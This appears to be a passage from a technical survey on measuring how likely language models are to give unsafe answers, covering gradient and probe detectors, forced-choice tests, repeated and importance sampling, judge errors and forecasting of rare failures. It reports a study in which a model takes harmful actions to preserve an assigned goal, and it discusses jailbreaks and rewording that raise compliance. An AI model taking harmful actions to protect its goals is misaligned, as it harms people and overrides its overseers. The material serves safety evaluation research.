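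### Gradient comparison

An earlier method, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), examines how a model's parameters would have to change to make it agree to a request. It pairs each prompt x with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss, −log P("Sure" | x), which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. In some parts of the network, the gradients for unsafe prompts point in similar directions, while those for safe prompts do not.

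The method measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It works in three steps:

1. Cut the parameter matrices into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in Llama-2 7B, and average the gradients of two unsafe reference prompts in each slice.
2. Keep the slices in which the unsafe prompts are much more similar to this average than two safe reference prompts are. If the unsafe prompts have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the safe ones −0.3 and −0.2, the gap is 1.1. The cutoff was 1, which about 200,000 slices passed.
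3. For a new prompt, compute the gradients in these slices and average their similarity to the unsafe reference. Flag the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe reached an AUPRC of 0.755, compared with 0.635 for the first Llama Guard. On XSTest, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard scored 0.889. These were good results in 2024 for a method that needs only four example prompts and no training. But at its threshold, GradSafe missed a third of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe. It also needs a backward pass through the network to compute gradients, which ordinary text generation doesn't require.

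### Forced choice

Another approach is to ask the model to choose between a harmful act and a refusal, and to read the probability of each choice. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests whether these probabilities predict what the model then does. It gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms. The model can either do the harm and preserve its goal, or refuse and lose the goal.

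The prompt describes both options, labels them A and B, and asks for one letter. With z for the logits of the two letters and T for the temperature, the probability of the harmful choice is:

w = σ((z_harm − z_refuse) / T)

The letter then stays in the transcript, and the model must call one of two simulated tools. One carries out the harm and the other declines it, so a fixed rule can label the action without a judge model.

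Jaipersaud and Creager also inserted each letter into otherwise identical transcripts to find out what follows it. After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After the refusal letter, it still did so 3.4% of the time. A harmful action can follow either letter, so its total probability is:

P(harmful action) = (1 − w) × 0.034 + w × 0.981 = 0.034 + 0.947w

If the harmful choice has a probability of 0.5, the formula predicts harmful actions in about 51% of responses. These predictions were close to the actual rate of harmful actions in 30 sampled responses per conflict. Using the same two constants for every conflict worked almost as well as letting them vary with the type of goal and harm.

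The formula is less informative about small risks. If w is 0.001, it predicts a rate of 3.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the 3.4% of cases in which the model acts harmfully after choosing to refuse. The formula also had little testing in the middle of the scale, since 197 of the 252 conflicts had results near 0 or 1.

A bigger weakness is that the letter the model chose is already in its context when it acts. Changing the letter moves the rate of harmful actions from 3% to 98%, so the choice may shape the action as well as predict it. The close fit is therefore weak evidence about a model that never had to choose a letter first.

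Jaipersaud and Creager tested 94 of the conflicts in other formats. They added a fictional scenario, changed how the model had to respond, and finally placed the conflict in a simulated mailbox.

| Format | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer with one letter | 37.5% |
| Scenario, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, call a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, harmful option stated | 45.3% |
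| Mailbox, harmful option must be inferred | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, facts must also be found | 2.8% |

The same conflict can therefore look rare or common depending on the format. In 84% of the runs behind the 2.8% in the last row, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the low figure doesn't mean that it usually refused. Roughly one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm.

Adding a scenario also changed the forced choice itself. On average, a conflict with even odds in the short prompt had a harmful-choice probability of only about 0.05% with the scenario added. The ranking of the conflicts changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two formats. A forced choice may therefore help find the riskiest cases even when its probabilities are far off.

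### What the signals predict

What a probe predicts depends on its training labels. Goel and colleagues trained their probe on labels for whether the instruction was harmful, not whether the model's response was. Its output is therefore a prompt harmfulness score, even though it comes from inside the answering model. They describe it as the probability that a prompt will elicit a harmful response.

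Results from Goel and colleagues show how far a probe's score can be from query risk. On 300 harmful instructions, the five models gave harmful answers to between 0.33% and 8.72% before any fine-tuning, while a probe that had learned its labels perfectly would score all 300 near 1. After they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.33% to 96.92%. Their probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, so its scores for these prompts would be the same before and after. Unchanged scores are fine for identifying harmful training examples, but they would be a serious error in an estimate of query risk.

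The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the probe's scores and human ratings of harmfulness. But this comparison used activations from finished answers, so it doesn't test what the probe can predict before the answer begins.

Sampling temperature causes another mismatch. It can change the query risk, but it doesn't affect the hidden state after the prompt, so the probe's score stays the same.

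A strong pull towards refusal is evidence that the request is harmful, but it also makes an unsafe answer less likely. If refusals are always safe, query risk is the product of two probabilities:

Q(x) = P(model complies | x) × P(answer is unsafe | x, model complies)

The table extends the invented example with a jailbreak that gets the model to agree to the malware request.

| Prompt | Prefix Probing score | Chance of compliance | Chance that a compliant answer is unsafe | Query risk |
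|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware request | 1.6 | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |
| Same request with a jailbreak | −1.0 | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Cake recipe | −1.7 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

A threshold of 0 flags the plain request, which the model almost always refuses, and misses the jailbreak. Reversing the score doesn't help, because the cake recipe would then look like the riskiest prompt. A useful estimate of query risk must combine how harmful the request is with how likely the model is to comply.

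Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their three strongest versions of Prefix Probing matched the best guards on average but scored only 81 to 82 on WildGuardTest, which contains many jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard's two larger versions and WildGuard scored about 89 on that test. Part of the gap may have other causes, since WildGuard and WildGuardTest come from the same project.

Prefix Probing's automatic search for openings ties it even more closely to harmfulness, because the search selects phrases that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Xie and colleagues also used labelled prompts to choose GradSafe's slices, and they tested it on prompt labels. Of the four signals, only the forced choice was tested against the model's own sampled behaviour.

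A developer could train a probe to predict query risk by sampling several of the same model's answers to each training prompt, having a judge label them, and using the unsafe share as the target. Mishra and colleagues' text classifiers improved greatly after being retrained on labels for answers, which suggests that this is worth trying with activations. It would take far more work than labelling prompts, especially for rare failures. If a prompt has a query risk of 0.001, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 sampled answers will be unsafe.

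### Recognising harm and producing it

Better labels may not be enough if a probe reads the wrong part of the model's computation. Evidence suggests that models use partly different parameters to recognise harmful requests and to produce harmful answers.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each parameter contributed to them. They then zeroed the largest contributors, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The zeroed parameters made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

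The models became much less able to give harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. They could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. Parameters that Orgad and colleagues identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about others, such as hate speech.

The models also refused more harmless requests, including some about financial advice, but greater caution doesn't seem to fully explain the drop in harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers fell sharply even with refusal disabled, and the models then often produced incoherent text instead. Removing random parameters of similar size didn't have the same effect.

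A harmfulness probe would presumably give similar scores before and after this change, because the models still recognised harmful requests, but their query risk under a jailbreak would be much lower afterwards. The experiment doesn't show which activations would make a better probe. The parameters it identified are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, and the separation was clearest in models that had already had safety training.

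### Access, retraining and unfamiliar prompts

These signals need different levels of access. Activation probes need the hidden states, and GradSafe needs the weights to compute gradients. Prefix Probing needs the probability of each token in a phrase the operator supplies, and a forced choice needs the probabilities of two possible answers. An operator who receives only finished text from another company's model can't compute any of these signals directly.

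These signals also have to be fitted to each model. A probe's weights apply to one model's activations, and GradSafe's slices apply to one model's parameters. Openings transfer somewhat better. Yang and colleagues found that openings from a smaller model usually worked on larger models in the same family, but those from larger models worked less well on smaller ones. Openings did not transfer well between reasoning and conversational models. The forced-choice values of 0.034 and 0.981 come from one model in one test format, so another model would need new measurements.

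Even when the model stays the same, a probe trained on blatantly harmful requests and maths problems may do badly on unfamiliar prompts, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a new kind of jailbreak. Doing well on held-out prompts from the same sources doesn't rule this out. A better test would use types of prompts absent from training and compare the probe's scores with how often the model gives unsafe answers.

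## Measuring a prompt's risk by repeated sampling

The most direct way to measure a prompt's risk is to send it to the model many times and count the unsafe answers. This avoids guessing how the harmfulness of a request relates to the model's willingness to comply, because each sampled answer reflects both. However, measuring a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers takes tens of thousands of samples. Several methods aim to reduce the number of samples, but none of them removes the mistakes the judge makes in labeling answers.

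### The direct estimate

The tester fixes the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and judge, draws n answers to the prompt, and counts the k answers that the judge labels unsafe. The estimate, often called a Monte Carlo estimate, is k/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true risk Q, is:

√(Q(1 − Q) / n)

When the risk is small, the standard error of its estimate is about 1/√k of the risk, where k is the number of unsafe answers observed. An estimate based on 100 unsafe answers is therefore typically off by about 10%. If the risk is 0.001, collecting that many takes about 100,000 samples.

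A confidence interval shows which risks are compatible with the count. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works even when k is tiny. At the 95% level, its lower limit is the risk at which the probability of k or more unsafe answers is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the risk at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%.

If k is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the tester can put the whole 5% on the upper limit U:

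(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Unsafe answers | Samples | Estimate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 to 0.0060 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.00030 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 to 0.00056 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00048 to 0.0018 |

Angell and colleagues use the last case as an example but misprint the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the lower limit. The correct value is 1.8 × 10⁻³.

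If a test of 500 answers finds none unsafe, the risk could still be 0.6%, which would mean 60 unsafe answers a day if users sent the prompt 10,000 times a day. Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million answers with none unsafe. These limits account only for chance in sampling, not for a faulty judge, another temperature or a different wording of the prompt.

### The worst of 25 answers

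*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) was an early study that used repeated sampling, though it measured toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. Its prompts were the beginnings of 100,000 sentences from web pages. Five language models of the time, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continued each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scored the continuations. For each model, *RealToxicityPrompts* reports the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

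On prompts that Perspective rated non-toxic, GPT-3's average maximum toxicity score was 0.52, and 50% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 87% of toxic prompts. *GLaM* (2021) repeated the procedure with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and also found that even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to produce at least one toxic continuation.

Both measures rise with the number of samples, even when the model stays the same. With no prompt, GPT-2's average maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. A share of 50% over 25 continuations can correspond to a rate as low as 2.7% per continuation. Results from different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses ten completions per prompt and also reports the average toxicity, which doesn't rise with the number of samples.

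One comparison in the original study has this problem. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt from unmodified GPT-2 but only ten with PPLM, a slow method of making GPT-2 less toxic. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 48% for GPT-2 and 17% for PPLM. With only ten continuations, GPT-2's share could have been as low as 23%, so much of PPLM's apparent advantage may come from the smaller number of draws.

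### Ten thousand answers per request

Angell and colleagues applied repeated sampling to models with safety training. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, and drew 10,000 answers to each from five small open models at a temperature of 1. A small language model fine-tuned to judge answers scored them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as unsafe.

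| Model | Requests with an unsafe answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one unsafe answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one greedy answer per request would have missed nearly all of these failures. It could also have made the wrong model look safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave unsafe answers to more requests.

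In the last column, the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were unsafe. A request with a risk of 0.0001 per answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer in that many samples. The column therefore shows roughly what share of requests have a risk above one in 10,000, but not how far above. The two columns also use different temperatures, so some of the gap between them would probably appear with just a few samples at a temperature of 1.

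### Importance sampling

The experiment took more than 15 million answers, and for most requests nearly all of them were safe. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from another model, called the proposal, that gives unsafe answers more often than the target, the model being measured. It then corrects for the difference between the two models. In Angell and colleagues' work, the proposal is a less safe variant of the target.

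Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target writes answer y, let q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal writes it, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. For n answers drawn from the proposal, the estimate is:

Q̂ = (1/n) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. If the proposal is 500 times as likely as the target to write a certain unsafe answer, that answer counts as 1/500.

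The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true risk, as long as the proposal can produce every unsafe answer that the target can. The proposal produces answer y with probability q, and the answer then contributes h · p/q, so its average contribution is q · h · p/q = p · h. Summing over all answers gives Q, the total probability that the target produces an unsafe answer.

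How far a single estimate strays from Q depends on the proposal:

Var(Q̂) = (1/n) · [Σ h(y) · p(y | x)² / q(y | x) − Q²]

The sum is large when some unsafe answers are much more likely under the target than under the proposal. The ideal proposal would produce only unsafe answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal Q, and a single sample would give the exact risk. Nobody can sample from that proposal directly, so testers look for one close to it.

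Suppose the true risk is 0.001, and the proposal gives unsafe answers half the time, with the same relative frequencies among them as in the target. Each unsafe answer has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so a sample contributes either 0.002 or 0 with equal probability. The standard deviation of one contribution is 0.001, and with 500 samples the standard error is 0.001 / √500, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling with 500 answers has a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻³, which is larger than the risk itself. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 answers to match the proposal's standard error.

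A poor proposal can produce a badly wrong estimate with no visible sign of error. Suppose the target's true risk is 0.001, and half of it comes from one kind of unsafe answer that the proposal produces only once in 10,000 samples. About 95% of runs with 500 samples will contain no such answer, and their estimates will cluster around 0.0005, half the true risk. In the other runs, a single such answer has a weight of 5 and adds 0.01 to the estimate, ten times the true risk. The average over all runs is still correct, but a tester usually has only one run.

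### How many samples it saves

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate risks around 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling also did at least as well as plain sampling on harmless questions that invite flattery or made-up facts, and its gains were largest where such answers were rarest. The reduction in answers is far below the factor of 1,000 in the toy case, presumably because a real proposal doesn't produce unsafe answers in the same proportions as the target.

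The main comparison takes its reference values from 10,000 plain samples and leaves out every request for which those samples contained no unsafe answer. The method would be most useful for these excluded requests, which make up about 82% of the total for Olmo-3-7B. Estimates such as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ have no direct check, since seeing even ten unsafe answers at that risk would take about 77 million samples.

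Two outside tests were less favourable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. For three types of harmful request, the average of five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. These risks were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to work well. Five plain sampling runs of the same size would together have had relative standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. Liu and colleagues' own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, so it shows no clear advantage over plain sampling here either.

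Their test on a tiny story-writing model used a rarer event, with a reference risk of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the importance-sampling estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The standard deviation for plain sampling would have been about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so importance sampling did not reduce the number of samples needed. The best version of the rival method reached 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which means it needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision.

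The alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, draws only from the target. It pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become unsafe, and copies or drops some while preserving each group's total weight. Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to become unsafe. The software replaces them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If ten of the 50 continuations turn out unsafe and no other answers do, the estimated probability of an unsafe answer is 0.004.

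A tester can reuse the samples after widening the definition of "unsafe" because they still represent the target's ordinary answers. In one test on the story model, lowering the toxicity cutoff raised the error of reused importance samples from 3% to 58%, while the error of the better versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2%.

Pernice and Aranguri report the second outside test in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They drew 100,000 answers per prompt from Qwen 3 4B and selected harmful prompts that would usually pass a test of 100 answers. They then tried to predict which of these prompts would produce at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Their method blends the model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measures compliance in the blends where it is common, and extrapolates the trend to the original model. It matched plain sampling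 with up to 30 times fewer answers and outperformed importance sampling.

This test ranked prompts, so it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate. Pernice and Aranguri also used the less safe variant as the proposal without tuning it, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for a proposal with low variance. Pernice and Aranguri's own method assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls along a straight line, which held in their data but isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. The two tests suggest that the 10- to 20-fold saving depends on a well-chosen proposal and may not carry over to other models or events.

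### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues found that rewording also changed the estimated risk of requests other than the question about xenophobic attitudes. They made the same comparison for 309 requests, with 25 rewordings each, and many estimates changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised Phi-4's estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015, and another raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 0 to 0.14.

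The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 new answers by plain sampling for both the original and the riskiest rewording of each of 100 requests. The table shows the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

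Rewording therefore does matter, although the new samples support this more strongly than they support the smallest original estimates. A tester with a fixed budget will often learn more from 1,000 answers to each of ten wordings than from 10,000 answers to one. Testers can also use the estimates as data for forecasts about untested prompts.

The riskiest wording matters more the more often people choose it. If one of 26 wordings has a risk of 0.14 and the others have almost none, the average risk is about 0.005 for users who pick a wording at random. The 0.14 is more relevant for a user who keeps rewording the request until the model complies.

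### Harmful reachability

Sampling uses only the tokens that the software happens to draw, although the model computes a probability for every alternative as well. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use these probabilities directly. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of all continuations of length L that the judge labels harmful:

H_L(x) = Σ P(y | x), over every y of L tokens with judge(y) = harmful

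If L is long enough for complete answers, this is the query risk. Listing every continuation is impossible, so Kapoor and colleagues build a small tree. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until they have two or have covered 99% of the probability, whichever comes first. After eight steps, the tree has at most 256 continuations. The judge labels each one, and the software adds up the probabilities of those it labels harmful.

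Suppose a model starts by refusing with probability 0.70 and by agreeing with probability 0.25, and the tree drops the remaining 0.05. After agreeing, the model continues to harmful content 80% of the time, so the harmful paths have total probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The dropped 0.05 could be harmful or harmless, so the reachability is between 0.20 and 0.25, even though greedy decoding would always show a refusal.

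Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. None of the models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, so looking at a single answer per request did not distinguish them. Their harmful reachability, however, was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

They also compared the results with actual samples. For 540 combinations of a request and a jailbreak template, they drew 100 answers from each model and had a different judge label them. The rank correlation between harmful reachability and the share of answers labeled unsafe ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing a template at random.

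That makes the method useful for deciding where to test, but its output is a poor substitute for query risk. Eight tokens are only about six words, so the judge labels just the beginning of an answer, and the model may still refuse later. The tree can also miss most of the probability. If the top two tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, the tree retains at least 92% of the total, but if they cover 80%, it retains only 17%. Because it keeps only the most likely tokens, it will also usually miss the one-in-10,000 paths that heavy sampling can find.

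### Judge errors under heavy sampling

Drawing more answers shrinks the sampling error but leaves the judge's errors in place. If the judge catches a share r of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured risk approaches:

r · Q + f · (1 − Q)

For a perfectly safe prompt, this equals f. A judge that is wrong once in 10,000 safe answers therefore can't distinguish a risk of 10⁻⁶ from zero, however many answers it checks.

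Counting requests with at least one flagged answer makes the problem worse. With the same judge and 10,000 answers, the chance of at least one false alarm on a perfectly safe prompt is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A test of entirely safe prompts would then show 63% of them as able to produce unsafe answers, almost the same as the 63.9% reported for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues don't report how often their judge wrongly flags safe answers.

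The results show that the same judge did not wrongly flag as many as one in 10,000 of Olmo-3-7B's safe answers to every request. At that rate, about 63% of the 313 requests would have had at least one flag, but only 17.9% did. The judge flagged none of the more than 2.5 million answers to the other 257 or so requests. Judges may find some models' refusals harder to classify than others, however, so the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could still include many false alarms.

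Error rates measured elsewhere are far higher than one in 10,000. The automated grader that Hu and colleagues tested on answers made 233 false alarms in 4,854 safe decisions, or 4.8%, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Individual words triggered 143 of the false alarms. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. The benchmark's designers preferred false alarms to missed hazards. It also consists of jailbreaks, whose answers are unusually hard to judge, and plain refusals should be much easier.

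A judge is likely to raise some false alarms in any large sample of answers to a harmful request. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 of a judge's labels and found 43 false alarms. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless text on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on answers that agree to a request but contain nothing useful. One widely used judge gave these answers an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions said to treat them as harmless.

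Importance sampling can magnify a false alarm. In the toy case with a risk of 0.001, safe answers make up half of the proposal's output and 99.9% of the target's, so a typical safe answer has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer among the 500 samples, that answer adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, four times the true risk. With one false alarm per 10,000 safe answers, this would happen in about 2.5% of runs.

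Judges are usually checked on too few answers to detect such error rates. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 answers and agreed closely with the judge. Even if all 185 answers had been safe and the judge had made no mistakes, the 3/n rule would still allow a false-positive rate of up to 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe answers without a false alarm.

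People can save a lot of time by reading only the flagged answers. If a judge flags ten answers in 10,000, a reviewer can check all ten in a few minutes and count the unsafe ones. This doesn't catch unsafe answers that the judge missed, but for rare risks, those usually distort the estimate less than false alarms do. If a judge misses 16.4% of unsafe answers, the estimate for a true risk of 0.001 only falls to 0.00084.

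## Extending measured risk to prompts that were not tested

Repeated sampling measures the query risk of the prompts that a tester chose, but users will send different ones, and an operator can't draw thousands of answers to each new prompt before replying. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the risk of a single new prompt from its text, and to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among many untested ones. Both kinds of prediction start from sampled answers to a limited set of prompts, and their accuracy depends on how closely that set resembles what users send later.

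### The wait for the first unsafe answer

Davidov and colleagues express a prompt's risk as a waiting time. If someone keeps drawing answers to the same prompt, T is the position of the first unsafe one:

T = min{ j ≥ 1 : judge(yⱼ) = unsafe }

They call T the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If the answers are independent and the query risk is p, T has a geometric distribution:

P(T ≥ t) = (1 − p)^(t − 1)

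Its average is 1/p, so a query risk of 0.001 means an average wait of 1,000 answers. Many waits are much shorter. To find the position L that T reaches with 90% probability, solve:

0.999^(L − 1) = 0.9, so L − 1 = log 0.9 / log 0.999 ≈ 105.3

If each query has a 0.001 risk of producing an unsafe answer, there is a 90% probability that the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than about the 106th. For small risks, this position is roughly 0.105 divided by the query risk, so a risk of 0.0001 puts it at about the 1,054th answer.

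When answers are independent, T and p carry the same information. But answers can depend on earlier ones, for example if an attacker rewrites the prompt after every refusal, or if a chat product takes earlier answers into account when it regenerates one. No single probability describes such a sequence, but T remains meaningful because there is still a first unsafe answer. The guarantee that Davidov and colleagues prove allows any dependence within a sequence, although neither of their two main experiments tests a dependent sequence.

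The tester can sample only a limited number of answers, C, for a prompt. If none of them is unsafe, the tester learns only that T is greater than C. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a clinical trial. With a query risk of 0.001 and a limit of ten answers, 99% of attempts are censored. Counting these prompts as harmless would understate their risk, and recording T as 10 would greatly overstate it.

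### A lower bound for a new prompt

Davidov and colleagues use methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored waiting times. They want a lower bound L(x) that they can compute from the text of a new prompt x, such that T is at least L(x) for 90% of future prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a quantile regression on prompts with sampled answers. For a prompt x and a level τ, it predicts q_τ(x), the value that T falls below with probability τ. If the regression were perfect, its prediction at τ = 0.1 would be the bound.
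2. Set aside other prompts for calibration. For each one, take the prediction at a higher level, such as τ = 0.2, and cap it at a maximum M. This is the number of answers f(x) that the prompt would need.
3. Choose at random which calibration prompts to sample. Prompt i has a probability πᵢ of receiving its f(xᵢ) answers and otherwise receives none. The software sets these probabilities to make the average of 1/πᵢ as small as possible while keeping the expected total number of answers within the budget B.
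4. For each candidate level τ, estimate how often the first unsafe answer came before q_τ(x). A sampled prompt has a weight of 1/πᵢ, so that it also stands for similar prompts that received no answers.
5. Take the largest τ at which this estimated error rate, and the rate at every lower level, is at most 10%. The bound for a new prompt is the regression's prediction at that level.

Step 3 makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√f(xᵢ), up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs 100 times as many answers as another is therefore a tenth as likely to be in the sample.

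The weights correct for this imbalance. Suppose half of 1,000 calibration prompts take little compute to test and always receive answers. The other half take a lot of compute and receive answers with probability 0.1, so the sample contains 500 low-compute prompts and about 50 high-compute ones. At some level τ, the first unsafe answer comes too early for 40 of the low-compute prompts and eight of the high-compute ones. Without weights, the error rate is 48/550, or 8.7%, which seems to meet the 10% target. With weights, it is (40 × 1 + 8 × 10)/1,000, or 12%, so the software must move to a lower τ, which lowers the bounds.

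After calibration, scoring a new prompt takes one call to the regression model and no sampled answers. Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide which prompts need stronger checks, or to limit how many answers a user may draw.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the regression is. A poor regression makes the bounds less useful, not invalid, since a bound of 1 is always true. But the guaranteed coverage is somewhat below 90%. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, it is:

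coverage ≥ 0.9 − √( (2γ² + 5)/n · log(1/δ) )

With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.1, this gives 87% if every weight is 1 and 75% if the largest weight is 10. Weights are large when the cap M is high compared with the average budget per prompt, so raising the cap allows longer bounds but weakens the guarantee unless the budget grows too.

### Results and the limits of average coverage

In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B completed 99,442 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts. The judge was Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, which labeled a completion unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million completions and used roughly 25 million of them to train the regression, with 500 for each of about 50,000 prompts.

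The full method came close to its 90% target at every calibration budget, with little variation over five runs. The uncalibrated regression was too cautious and gave shorter bounds than necessary, but in a separate experiment on synthetic data it wasn't cautious enough and fell short of 90%. Always shifting its predictions in one direction therefore can't fix it. A simpler scheme that gave every prompt the same random budget, regardless of its text, produced invalid bounds when the budget was small.

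The cap was below 2,400 answers in every run, so no prompt could receive a longer bound. A 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to a query risk of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. The method as tested therefore can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in 100,000 answers from one that fails once in a million.

The classifier's false alarms also lower the bounds. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 safe answers, even a perfectly harmless prompt would have a true 90% bound of only 106 answers. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the classifier's labels as correct because nobody could check millions of answers by hand.

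The most serious limit is that the 90% is an average over all prompts. Suppose an operator scores 1,000 prompts and flags the 100 with the lowest bounds as risky. Coverage of 90% allows 100 wrong bounds. If 50 of them fall among the risky prompts, the bounds hold for 50% of the risky group and 94% of the rest, and the average is still 90%. Coverage can also fall below 90% among the prompts with the highest bounds, where an operator might skip further checks. Operators compute risk scores to treat some prompts differently from others, so the guarantee doesn't cover the decisions that matter most. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming 90% coverage among the prompts with the lowest or highest bounds, and they plan to extend the method to selected groups.

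### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer about to release a model may care more about the worst prompt it will receive than about any other single prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the risk from that worst prompt using a test with far fewer prompts than the model will receive after release. Their method uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

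Let Q(n) be the query risk that one prompt in n exceeds. It is a rough forecast of the highest risk among n prompts. The method first converts each query risk p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with the risk but spreads out tiny probabilities. Jones and colleagues then assume that the upper tail of the scores approaches the Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that extreme value theory allows. In that case, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score is a straight line in the tail:

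log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast (the paper prints the second formula with the sign of b reversed):

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)), where ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

To fit the line, they take these steps:

1. Draw m prompts from the same source as the future prompts and estimate the query risk of each.
2. Convert the risks to scores and keep the ten highest.
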